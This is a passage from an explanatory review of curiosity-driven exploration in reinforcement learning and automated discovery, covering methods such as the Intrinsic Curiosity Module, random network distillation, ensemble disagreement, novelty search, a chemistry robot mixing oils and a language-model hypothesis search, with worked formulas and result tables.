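Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module contains two models. The *inverse model* receives two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. In learning to do this, it reduces each screen to a list of numbers, or features, written φ. The leaves give no clue to the agent's action, so the model has no reason to include them. The *forward model* takes the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the features of the next screen. The intrinsic reward is the size of its error:

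i = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction, φ is what the features turned out to be and η is a scaling factor.

The main test was a maze of nine rooms in the 3D game Doom, where the only reward was for reaching a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned the task, while agents that predicted either pixels or features learned it. From 350 steps away, only the agent that predicted features succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three that Pathak and colleagues ran for each method. When they filled 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task, the feature-predicting agent still got a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting one struggled.

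The method also got an agent through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. The agent learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenes it could already predict. A pit that required an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses stopped it there.

### The television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. In the 48 Atari games, the agents were never rewarded for the score, but they still scored higher than random play in 70% of the games when a fixed random network supplied the features, and in 75% when an inverse model supplied them. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned.

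Burda and colleagues suggest that the curious agents' success has more to do with game design than with curiosity. Designers encourage players to continue by putting new sights along the route to success, so an agent that looks for new sights will often score by accident. In a few games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play.

None of the games seemed to contain the kind of unlearnable noise that traps an agent rewarded for its errors, so the researchers built an environment that did, starting with another maze of nine rooms and a reward only at the end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

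The inverse model had worked despite white noise in Doom, but the agent couldn't influence that noise. In the maze, a new picture on the television is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel. Encoding the picture therefore helps the inverse model infer the agent's action, but the forward model still can't predict the next picture.

### Random network distillation

Much the same team then found a way to keep prediction error but remove randomness from the thing the agent predicts. *Random network distillation*, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x), which has no meaning. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list, f̂(x), and the intrinsic reward is its error:

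i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error measures novelty rather than surprise. The predictor receives an observation and then estimates the target network's response to it, without forecasting anything about the world. The error is large when the predictor has trained on few similar observations. A familiar object in an unexpected place would give the agent little reward if the whole scene resembled others it had encountered.

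Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little relevant data, randomness in the answer, a model too simple or too poorly informed to get the answer right, and a learning process that fails to find the best solution. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND removes the second because the target always gives the same response to the same input, and the third because the predictor can be at least as complex as the target. To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on many images of the handwritten digit 0 and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

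They then compared RND to the same learning program without a bonus, and to a version that predicted the next observation. The table gives average final scores on six hard games.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Predicting the next observation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
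| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND did far better than both alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next observation kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent on the threshold could not predict whether its next step would take it across. The doorway therefore had the same effect as the television, though nobody had designed it to.

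RND still couldn't plan far ahead. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on earlier ones. The RND agent rarely did this, because saving keys brought too little intrinsic reward to make up for the points it lost.

### Later work on the bonus

Researchers have since found other faults in RND. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND needs a well-chosen initial random network and that its reward fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tackles inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target's output from a probability distribution. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses a single prediction loss both to learn a representation of the world and to reward the agent. It outperformed both RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on the ten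 Atari games that are hardest to explore.

The television problem is now less serious. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an agent that estimates how much of its prediction error comes from randomness. In a grid world with a television that the agent could switch on, it explored almost as well as it did without the television, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places.

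RND is only partly immune to distraction by a television. Its predictor could learn the fixed answer for each picture, but a television that keeps changing will keep showing pictures the predictor has not been trained on. In a maze test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained to reach a single goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

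The methods of 2017 and 2018 are still standard baselines. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which applies theories of intrinsic motivation to the behaviour of fruit flies, includes RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module among seven curiosity methods. Another of the seven, γ-Progress, dates from 2020 and rewards learning progress in a neural network, so the obstacle that Pathak and colleagues described was soon overcome.

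### Disagreement between models

Much recent work trains a group of networks, called an ensemble, on the agent's experience to predict what will happen next, and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. In unfamiliar situations, the predictions differ because the networks have had too little data to learn from. If the agent watches television static, the networks should all eventually learn to predict the same average grey, so the disagreement disappears even though the prediction errors remain. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls uncertainty that more data can reduce *epistemic* and uncertainty that more data cannot reduce *aleatoric*, and warns that some intrinsic rewards mix the two.

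Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, turn disagreement into an estimate of information gain:

I = Σ log(1 + dⱼ²/σ²)

Here dⱼ is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions for the jth quantity, such as the angle of a joint, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the squared disagreement about one joint is three times the noise variance, that joint contributes log 4, or 1.39 nats. When the squared disagreement shrinks to a tenth of the noise variance, the contribution falls to about 0.10 nats. The formula gives an upper limit on the information gain and is exact if the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve.

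The agent also has to balance information against its task's reward. A fixed weight on information that suits one task may be wrong for another. MaxInfoRL adjusts the weight during training so that the agent seeks at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself would. An earlier automatic method that Sukhija and colleagues tested soon cut the weight to zero, which left the agent with no curiosity.

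They ran each method five times on standard simulated control tasks. The baselines were the widely used learning program SAC, two versions that used an intrinsic reward for the first quarter of training and then switched to the task reward, and two that added an intrinsic reward to the task reward throughout. Some baselines matched MaxInfoRL on some tasks but failed on others, while MaxInfoRL did well on all of them. On a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, MaxInfoRL did better than SAC at walking and running but was slightly slower to learn to stand, which requires little exploration.

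The most informative test added a penalty for large actions, which an engineer might include to make a robot move gently. Under this penalty, agents that explore at random learn to keep still, because their early movements are penalized and achieve nothing. SAC had this problem with a simulated cart and pole and a simulated walker. MaxInfoRL kept trying informative movements and performed best. On the simpler task of swinging up a pendulum, it succeeded within 10,000 steps. It requires extra computation because the agent has to train the whole ensemble.

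### Foundation models that judge what is interesting

Disagreement can't tell an agent whether the thing it would learn is useful. A robot arm at a desk can learn a great deal about its own movements by waving in the air. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, address this with a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of human-made text and images. The method has four steps:

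1. An agent rewarded for model disagreement explores and collects images.
2. GPT-4 compares the images in pairs and picks the more interesting one.
3. A smaller network learns from these choices to give any image a score for interest.
4. A new agent explores, and its reward combines this score with model disagreement.

The weight on disagreement depends on the interest score. While the score is low, the agent mainly tries to raise it, for example by walking towards a key. Once the score passes a threshold, disagreement gets more weight, so the agent tries new things with whatever it has found.

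Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in dungeons from the game MiniHack, with ten runs per method. SENSEI picked up more keys, opened more locked doors and completed the tasks more often than Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks only disagreement, though neither agent received any reward for doing so. In Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with drawers, blocks and buttons, SENSEI handled most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did, averaged over three runs per method. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, while RND mostly moved it around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons.

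An agent that followed only the interest score would carry the key to the chest and then stay there. Standing beside the chest with a key scored highly, while opening the chest ended the episode and with it the reward. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents driven by novelty alone could also get stuck, going back and forth among a few states, and combinations of motives worked better.

The experience that SENSEI gathered also helped an agent learn the dungeon tasks afterwards. On one task, PPO, a standard program that learned from scratch, needed more than 20 million steps, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a factor of 100. That would be about 200,000 steps, so the figure apparently leaves out the 500,000 steps of free exploration and another 500,000 to collect images for GPT-4. Including them reduces the advantage to a factor of about 17.

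In terms of Wu's two-step scheme, SENSEI gets its measure of interest from human culture instead of a Wundt curve. This suits a desk or a dungeon, where people already know what tends to matter. It may work less well where they don't, because GPT-4 may not recognise important things that people have never described. GPT-4's judgments also get worse when objects block the camera's view, so the researchers gave it a second camera angle on the desk.

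### Curiosity in training language models

Exploration is also a problem in training language models. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it write out solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarding it when the final answer is right. During this training, the model tends to settle early on a few familiar ways of reasoning and stop trying others.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar solutions. They converted each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and gave a bonus to solutions in rarely used cells. This failed because most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones. The numbers did not capture how one line of reasoning differed from another.

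They then used the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The bonus is the average Shannon surprise of the tokens it chose:

B = −(1/T) Σ log P(token)

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gave each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. At 0.5 each, B is 0.69. Since the model wrote the solution itself, no forecast about the outside world has failed. The bonus is closer to novelty as rarity, because it is high for solutions that the model seldom writes.

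A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped it:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, κ is 4 and ω is 1. The total reward is then between 1 and 1.25 for a right answer and between −1 and −0.75 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer's total stays negative however novel it is. The total is highest for unusual right answers and lowest for confident wrong ones. Penalizing confident mistakes more than other mistakes requires a negative reward for wrong answers, because if r were 0, the cap would also be 0.

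A second bonus is based on disagreement between reward estimates. Some training programs include a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written solution will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model where the outputs differed. They proved that in a simplified setting this bonus matches one based on visit counts, so it can replace direct counting, which had failed.

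The curiosity bonus raised scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points compared with the same training without it. That is about one more problem solved out of the 30 set each year across two papers. The bonus also reduced a side effect of ordinary training, in which the model's confidence gradually becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

### What a physical body changes

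Simulated agents can practise far more than any robot, so for a physical robot, the number of steps a method needs may matter more than its final score. Each of the RND agents in the main Atari experiments took about 490 million actions. The robot dog in the Playground Experiment took one action per second, and at that pace that many actions would take nearly 16 years. SENSEI's 500,000 steps of free exploration in a dungeon would take about six days, and MaxInfoRL's 10,000 steps with the pendulum would take just under three hours.

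One way around this is to use curiosity only in training and then give the robot the finished controller. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) used RND to train a "teacher" controller for a humanoid. Without the RND bonus, the teacher barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, despite a separate reward for lifting them. The researchers gave RND only the positions of the feet and the height of the ground nearby, so the bonus rewarded foot positions that were unusual for the terrain. *Think on your feet* (2025) trained human-like walking in a similar way, with a count-based bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the robot has been in roughly the same state.

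These robots benefit from curiosity during training, but they no longer look for anything new when they walk around a building. How well their learned behavior works there depends on how closely the training conditions matched the real ones.

*SOMBRL* (2025) included an experiment on a physical remote-controlled car that makes fast, difficult manoeuvres, whereas MaxInfoRL's main tests and SENSEI's were all in simulation. Like MaxInfoRL, the method rewards disagreement among models. In simulations of the car, this bonus made little difference when the task gave frequent rewards, but it helped when rewards were sparser.

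Physical robots can also break. Once the RND agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often spent its time near danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations remained novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them. They also let the curiosity reward continue past "game over", reasoning that a player who dies attempting a difficult jump loses only the time it takes to get back there. Continuing the reward helped the agent find more rooms. But a fall down a flight of stairs can damage a robot, and the robot does not automatically return to the top.

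The humanoid's ordinary rewards had made it too cautious to lift its feet, and a bonus that encouraged risk corrected that. A fall in simulation damages nothing, so a designer can let an agent take more risks there than on the real machine. Sancaktar and colleagues argue that judgments of interest could also make exploration safer, because a robot that handles objects purposefully should do less damage than one that flails. They have not tested this on a physical robot.

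Noise is also a problem for robots, because wheels slip and motors do not carry out commands exactly. The effect is much like the random repetition of actions that kept an agent in a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, and a robot rewarded for its prediction errors could get stuck in similar places in any building. Rewards based on disagreement should be less affected by noise, provided the ensemble has enough data to learn what is random. A designer can also leave noisy readings out of the bonus, as the humanoid's designers did by using only foot positions and ground heights, but must know in advance which readings matter.

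### When simpler methods do as well

Many tasks do not need rewards for novelty or surprise. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that occasional random actions are enough for a large proportion of Atari games. In the RND comparison of six hard games, no method scored in Pitfall! and the bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent without a bonus averaged about 2,500 points, and the bonus roughly tripled that score.

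Plan2Explore was the leading method for exploring from images, but in SENSEI's experiments, an agent that had first explored with it did not consistently learn the dungeon tasks faster than one that started from scratch. Exploring by disagreement had taught the agent about the dungeon, but often not about the parts the tasks required. Macedo's surprise-driven agent had a similar problem with mapping.

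Better data can also replace exploration. By 2018, several programs had learned Montezuma's Revenge from recordings of expert players and matched or beat human experts, scoring well above RND's average. The comparison is not quite fair, because those programs played a version without random repetition of actions, where an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence. Still, an engineer who can show a robot how to open a drawer has little reason to wait for it to learn this by exploring. Demonstrations are less useful when nobody knows what the robot should do, or when it has to go somewhere no person has been.

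Curiosity therefore has its clearest advantage where rewards are sparse and demonstrations are unavailable. Elsewhere it may only save time. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, robots without curiosity eventually completed 80.8% of their tasks but needed twice as much training as robots whose curiosity covered all their senses. The additional training takes some extra computing time in simulation, and on a physical robot it would also double the hours of wear.

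## Searching for new patterns and findings

The curious agents described so far mostly explore places. The same ideas can also guide a search through the ways a robot could walk, the mixtures a chemist could make from four oils, or the claims a scientist could test on a dataset. A program tries one possibility, records the result, and uses its records to choose the next.

### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes *novelty search*, a variant of the evolutionary algorithm. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each by how close it comes to a goal, and recombines and randomly changes the best to produce new candidates. Novelty search instead scores each candidate by how differently it behaves from the others.

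The designer has to describe behaviour in numbers. In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze, and its behaviour was the point where the robot ended up. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. **Run** a candidate and record its behaviour.
2. **Compare** that behaviour with the current population and with an *archive* of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.
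3. **Score** the candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours.
4. **Store** the behaviour in the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. **Breed** new candidates from those with the highest scores.

The novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the ith nearest neighbour of behaviour x. In the maze, k was 15 and the distance was squared. To take a smaller example with k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours ended 2, 3 and 4 units away scores (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or 9.7. A robot in a crowded corner, with neighbours 0.5, 0.5 and 1 unit away, scores 0.5. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

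The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal. The table shows how many runs solved it under different conditions.

| What the algorithm rewarded | Runs that solved the maze |
|---|---|
| A new final position | 39 of 40 |
| A new final position, with the archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
| A new distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 |

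Selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. A robot in a dead end beside the goal scored well, while one that had started along the real route scored badly, because that route first led away from the goal. The algorithm therefore bred from the first robot and discarded the second. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and frees them when you push them together. In novelty search, a dead end stops scoring well once enough robots have finished there, and any robot that gets further along an unused corridor has offspring.

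Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to mislead a goal-seeking search, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the methods compare on ordinary tasks. In an easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, though novelty search needed about a third as many trials. A better test is their experiment with a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, networks bred for novelty averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for networks bred for distance. Early networks fell over, but novelty search rewarded them for falling in new ways. Once those ran out, a robot could do something new only by staying up for longer.

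### What counts as different

Lehman and Stanley also removed two walls from the hard maze, so that the robot could leave it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always end somewhere new by going a little further into the empty space outside. Pursuing the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

Novelty search did about as well when it described a robot's behaviour by 200 positions along its path instead of one, so a long description was not a problem in itself. It still worked, but took about three times as long, when the maze was divided into a grid of four by four squares and all robots in the same square counted as identical. Describing behaviour by distance from the goal made the search much less effective, because it treated robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same.

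*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) offers an explanation for why some descriptions of behavior work better than others. It considers the chance that a candidate's descendants will reach a given level of success after a given number of random changes. If two candidates have the same prospects, the description should treat them as the same, or the search will waste trials on both. If their prospects differ, merging them may cause the search to overlook the better one. The idea fits the maze results well, but a designer cannot use it to choose a description, because calculating these prospects for a real task would require already knowing the solution.

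Later experiments confirm how much depends on the description:

- In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), a larger description of a robot swarm included its movement and its distance from a charging station. The search could then produce endless variations in which no robot survived.
- *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used novelty search to look for faults in trained agents. It found 90% more faults than random testing with one description of behaviour and about 20% fewer with another.
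- *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) found that random sampling always beat novelty search when the image-recognition network ResNet-18 supplied the description.

A common remedy is to partly restore the goal. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a performance score to the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley tried giving credit for novelty only to candidates that meet a minimum standard. Researchers are still developing both pure novelty search and versions that mix in performance, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats the two as separate problems. In its mixed version, a weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between performance and novelty.

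Surprise can also replace novelty in this kind of search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes a method that rewards candidates for departing from predicted behaviour instead of past behaviour. In the most deceptive of its mazes, surprise search succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and goal-seeking search in none. The difference between surprise search and novelty search was larger than chance would usually produce, but the two did not differ significantly in efficiency in an easier maze.

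### Patterns in an artificial world

Novelty search breeds from unusual parents and relies on some of their offspring being unusual too, so it cannot aim at a particular new behaviour. In another family of methods, the program sets its own targets.

*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) used such a method to explore Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and simple rules about its neighbours determine its next state. Lenia's cells can take any value from 0 to 1. Some starting patterns die out and others spread over the whole grid, but a few settle into compact shapes that look like microscopic animals. People had found these shapes mainly by adjusting the settings by hand and watching the results.

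The program first runs 1,000 experiments with random settings. For each of the next 4,000, it picks a random target, a description of a pattern it might produce. It finds the past experiment whose result came closest to the target, changes that experiment's settings slightly at random, runs the new version and stores the result. Many targets are impossible to reach, but trying to reach them still moves the search towards unusual patterns.

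Reinke and colleagues measured variety by dividing a space of pattern descriptions into small bins and counting how many bins each method reached. Random search tried the most varied settings but did not find the most varied patterns, because many different settings produce similar patterns. Setting targets worked better if the program had a suitable way to describe patterns.

The study compared four kinds of description. The first used five measurements that a person had chosen, such as the pattern's total activity and its asymmetry. The second came from a neural network that had learned to compress 558 example patterns, half of them animals that a human expert had found. The third came from a network that learned from the program's own results during the search, and the fourth came from an untrained network with random weights.

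The two trained networks led to a wider variety of animals than the hand-chosen measurements did, and the network trained without expert examples did as well as the one trained with them. With the random network, the program lost most of its advantage over random search. Fixed random features had been good enough for curious agents in Atari games, but this program has to find the past pattern most like its target, so similar patterns need similar descriptions.

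The trained networks succeeded partly by luck. Networks of this type tend to keep a pattern's outline and lose its fine detail, and Lenia's animals differ mostly in outline, while the patterns that fill the grid differ mostly in detail. The bins were also based partly on a network of the same type, which may have favoured the methods that used one, although Reinke and colleagues used the hand-chosen measurements for the bins as well. A collection can be highly varied by one description and monotonous by another, and *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness ?* (2023) concludes that complex systems have no single correct measure of interesting variety.

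### The robot that mixed oils

In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) took the same approach in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Glasgow. Their robot mixed four oils, placed four droplets of the mixture in a dish of soapy water and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can move by themselves, divide and merge, and chemists study them as simple models of early cells.

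The researchers chose to have the robot measure the droplets' average speed and average number. Before each experiment, the program picked a random combination of speed and number as its target. It then used all its earlier results to estimate which recipe was most likely to produce that combination, and the robot tried the recipe. Each run started with no data and lasted 1,000 experiments, or about 31 hours at 111 seconds per experiment.

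At 27 °C, the program covered an average of 73.4% of the space of possible behaviours over three runs, while random recipes covered 22.5%. The program needed 128 experiments to match the variety that random recipes produced in 1,000. The abstract reports "an order of magnitude" more variety, but the measured coverage was 3.3 times as high. The larger figure is closer to the increase in the number of experiments with fast droplets, which was 14-fold.

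The unexpected finding came from an inconsistency in the first set of runs. The third run produced no droplets faster than 5 millimetres per second, although the robot had used the same oils and program as before. The researchers checked the chemicals, the robot and the video tracking, and decided that the most likely cause was the room temperature, which nobody had recorded. They then repeated the runs at two controlled temperatures and counted the experiments in which droplets moved faster than 3 millimetres per second.

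| | 22.6 °C | 27.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set targets | 93 | 395 |
| Random recipes | 19 | 29 |

A difference of about four degrees had a large effect on the droplets. Further experiments showed that a droplet of one recipe speeds up, slows down and speeds up again, and that both peaks in speed are earlier and higher in warmer water. The researchers traced the first peak mainly to the dissolving of one oil, pentanol, and the second to the chemical breakdown of another.

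Grizou and colleagues conclude that random search could not have revealed the temperature effect with the same budget. That is a little too strong, because the count for random recipes also rose by about half, from 19 to 29, and with three runs at each temperature, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But a chemist would have had much less reason to investigate that rise than the one from 93 to 395.

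The robot was never surprised, because its program predicted the results of recipes within a run but made no prediction that one run would resemble another. The program produced enough fast droplets that people noticed when they were missing, and people explained why. People had also decided what to measure, which Grizou and colleagues name as a limit on what the robot could find. For example, it could not have searched for droplets of an unusual shape, because it did not measure shape.

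### Foundation models that compare patterns

A designer can avoid choosing measurements by borrowing them from a foundation model. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use a vision-language model, which converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers. A picture and a sentence that describes it get similar lists, and so do two pictures with similar content. This makes three kinds of search possible:

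- for a simulation whose images match a written description;
- for a simulation that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones;
- for a set of simulations that differ as much as possible from one another.

The method, called ASAL, works in Lenia, the original Game of Life, and simulations of flocking and of interacting particles. The second and third searches closely resemble novelty search, but use the model's lists to describe behaviour.

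The first search needs a person to write the description. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead uses another model to propose a new target after each round, and ASAL then searches for a version of Lenia that reaches it. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with self-set goals to discover and control self-organising patterns.

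A model trained on human pictures and captions should be good at detecting differences that people have words for. It may be worse at telling apart patterns unlike anything in its training data, which are the ones that someone searching for unknown forms of life would most want to find. ResNet-18's poor performance with the robot swarms shows that a network trained on everyday images doesn't necessarily provide a useful description of behaviour.

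### Searching for surprising hypotheses

The most ambitious of these programs search for scientific findings. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives a group of language-model agents a dataset but no research question. The agents propose a hypothesis, plan an analysis to test it, write and run the code, and check the result. The system then uses a measure based on Bayesian surprise to reward the hypothesis if the result changes the model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

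To measure the model's belief, the system prompts it 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The answers vary because the model generates text partly at random. The system then adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so that no belief starts at absolute certainty. If 24 of the 30 real answers are "true", the average belief is 25/32, or 0.78.

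After the analysis, the system asks another 30 times, now with the results included, and pools both sets of answers. If only 3 of the new answers are "true", the updated belief is (25 + 3)/62, or 0.45, and the Bayesian surprise is about 7.6 nats. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the system counts the result as a surprise and gives a reward of 1. If 12 of the new answers are "true", the belief falls only to 0.60 and the reward is 0.

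Pooling the answers from before and after the analysis preserves some influence from the model's earlier belief. In one test, the model was 96% confident that health strongly predicts lifespan. The researchers then gave it 25 statements in favour and 25 against. When they asked it directly, its confidence fell to 51%, as if it had no earlier opinion, while the pooled calculation gave 74%. However, pooling makes the firmest beliefs very hard to overturn. If all 30 answers before the analysis are "true", the belief reaches 0.5 only if all 30 afterwards are "false".

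The system searches by growing a tree of hypotheses. Each new hypothesis comes from a model that has the earlier experiments on the same branch as context. To decide which branch to extend, the system adds two numbers:

score = (surprises in the branch ÷ visits to it) + C √(2 ln Nₚ ÷ N)

Here N is the number of visits to the branch, Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much the system favours rarely visited branches. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 100 visits. A branch with 20 surprises in 50 visits scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83, while one with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The system would extend the second branch because it has had so few visits.

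Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods that used the same reward, and it did best on 17 of the 21.

They also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering to judge more than 500 hypotheses, with three judges for each. For each reward used to guide the search, the table gives the shares of hypotheses that the judges found surprising, interesting and useful.

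| Reward | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's beliefs | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model's own rating of surprise | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model's own rating of interest | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model's own rating of usefulness | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Measuring how a model's answers change was therefore a far better guide to human surprise than asking the model whether a finding was surprising. The 67% figure is a little puzzling, because the published results give 62 to 66% for judges with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject. An average of these could not exceed 66%, so the 67% may come from a majority vote.

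But the judges found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. It could also mean that surprise adds little to a finding's value, at least to these judges.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues revised the method. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers had exaggerated moderate beliefs. It can also decline to comment, which separates ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. The reward now grows with the size of the change in belief, so a result that moves the belief almost to the threshold still earns some reward.

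### New to the program, new to people, or wrong

A program can measure novelty only against what it has stored, as each artist in the Digital Clockwork Muse judged pictures against its own memory. Its discoveries may therefore already be known to people. For example, some of the animals that Reinke and colleagues' program discovered in Lenia closely resemble ones a human expert had already found. Because the program found them without the expert's examples, they are good evidence that the method works, but they add nothing to what people know about Lenia.

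Other results are new to everyone but uninteresting. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search can continue long after a robot has solved the maze, producing networks that make the robot stop at slightly different points. Each network is new by the program's measure, but the only difference a person sees is where the robot stops.

A language model's stored experience is what it learned in training. Agarwal and colleagues say that their system expands the model's own knowledge, and they expect the limits of that knowledge to approach the limits of human knowledge as models improve. Their experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A better-informed model should be surprised less often by things that specialists already know. It would still need to check the literature, because its surprise does not establish that a finding is new. Several of the datasets came from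 published studies, so other researchers had already analysed them.

Errors are a more serious problem, because a search for surprises also selects for mistakes. Most of the system's surprises were cases where the model had believed a hypothesis and the analysis failed to support it. Suppose the model believes 100 hypotheses and 90 of them are true. An analysis that detects 80% of real effects will miss 18 of the true ones. If it also correctly rejects nine or ten of the false ones, about two-thirds of the surprises will be real effects that the analysis missed. This share grows as the model's beliefs become more accurate.

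Agarwal and colleagues had human reviewers check the analyses for 175 hypotheses from one dataset. The reviewers found that about 98.6% of the planned experiments were valid and that the code carried out about 98% of them faithfully. These figures measure whether the program ran a sensible test, but a sensible test can still miss an effect or find one by chance, and the check would not catch faulty data. The overall rate also does not show whether mistakes are more common among the surprising results. If 2% of all analyses are faulty and only 10% of results are surprising, faulty analyses could account for up to a fifth of the surprises.

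The Glasgow chemists faced the same question when their third run looked wrong, and answered it by ruling out errors, repeating the experiment under controlled conditions and finding a mechanism. A program that searches existing data cannot always collect more, but it can set part of the dataset aside before it starts and test each surprise on that part. This would catch many chance findings, though a fault in the data collection would affect both parts.
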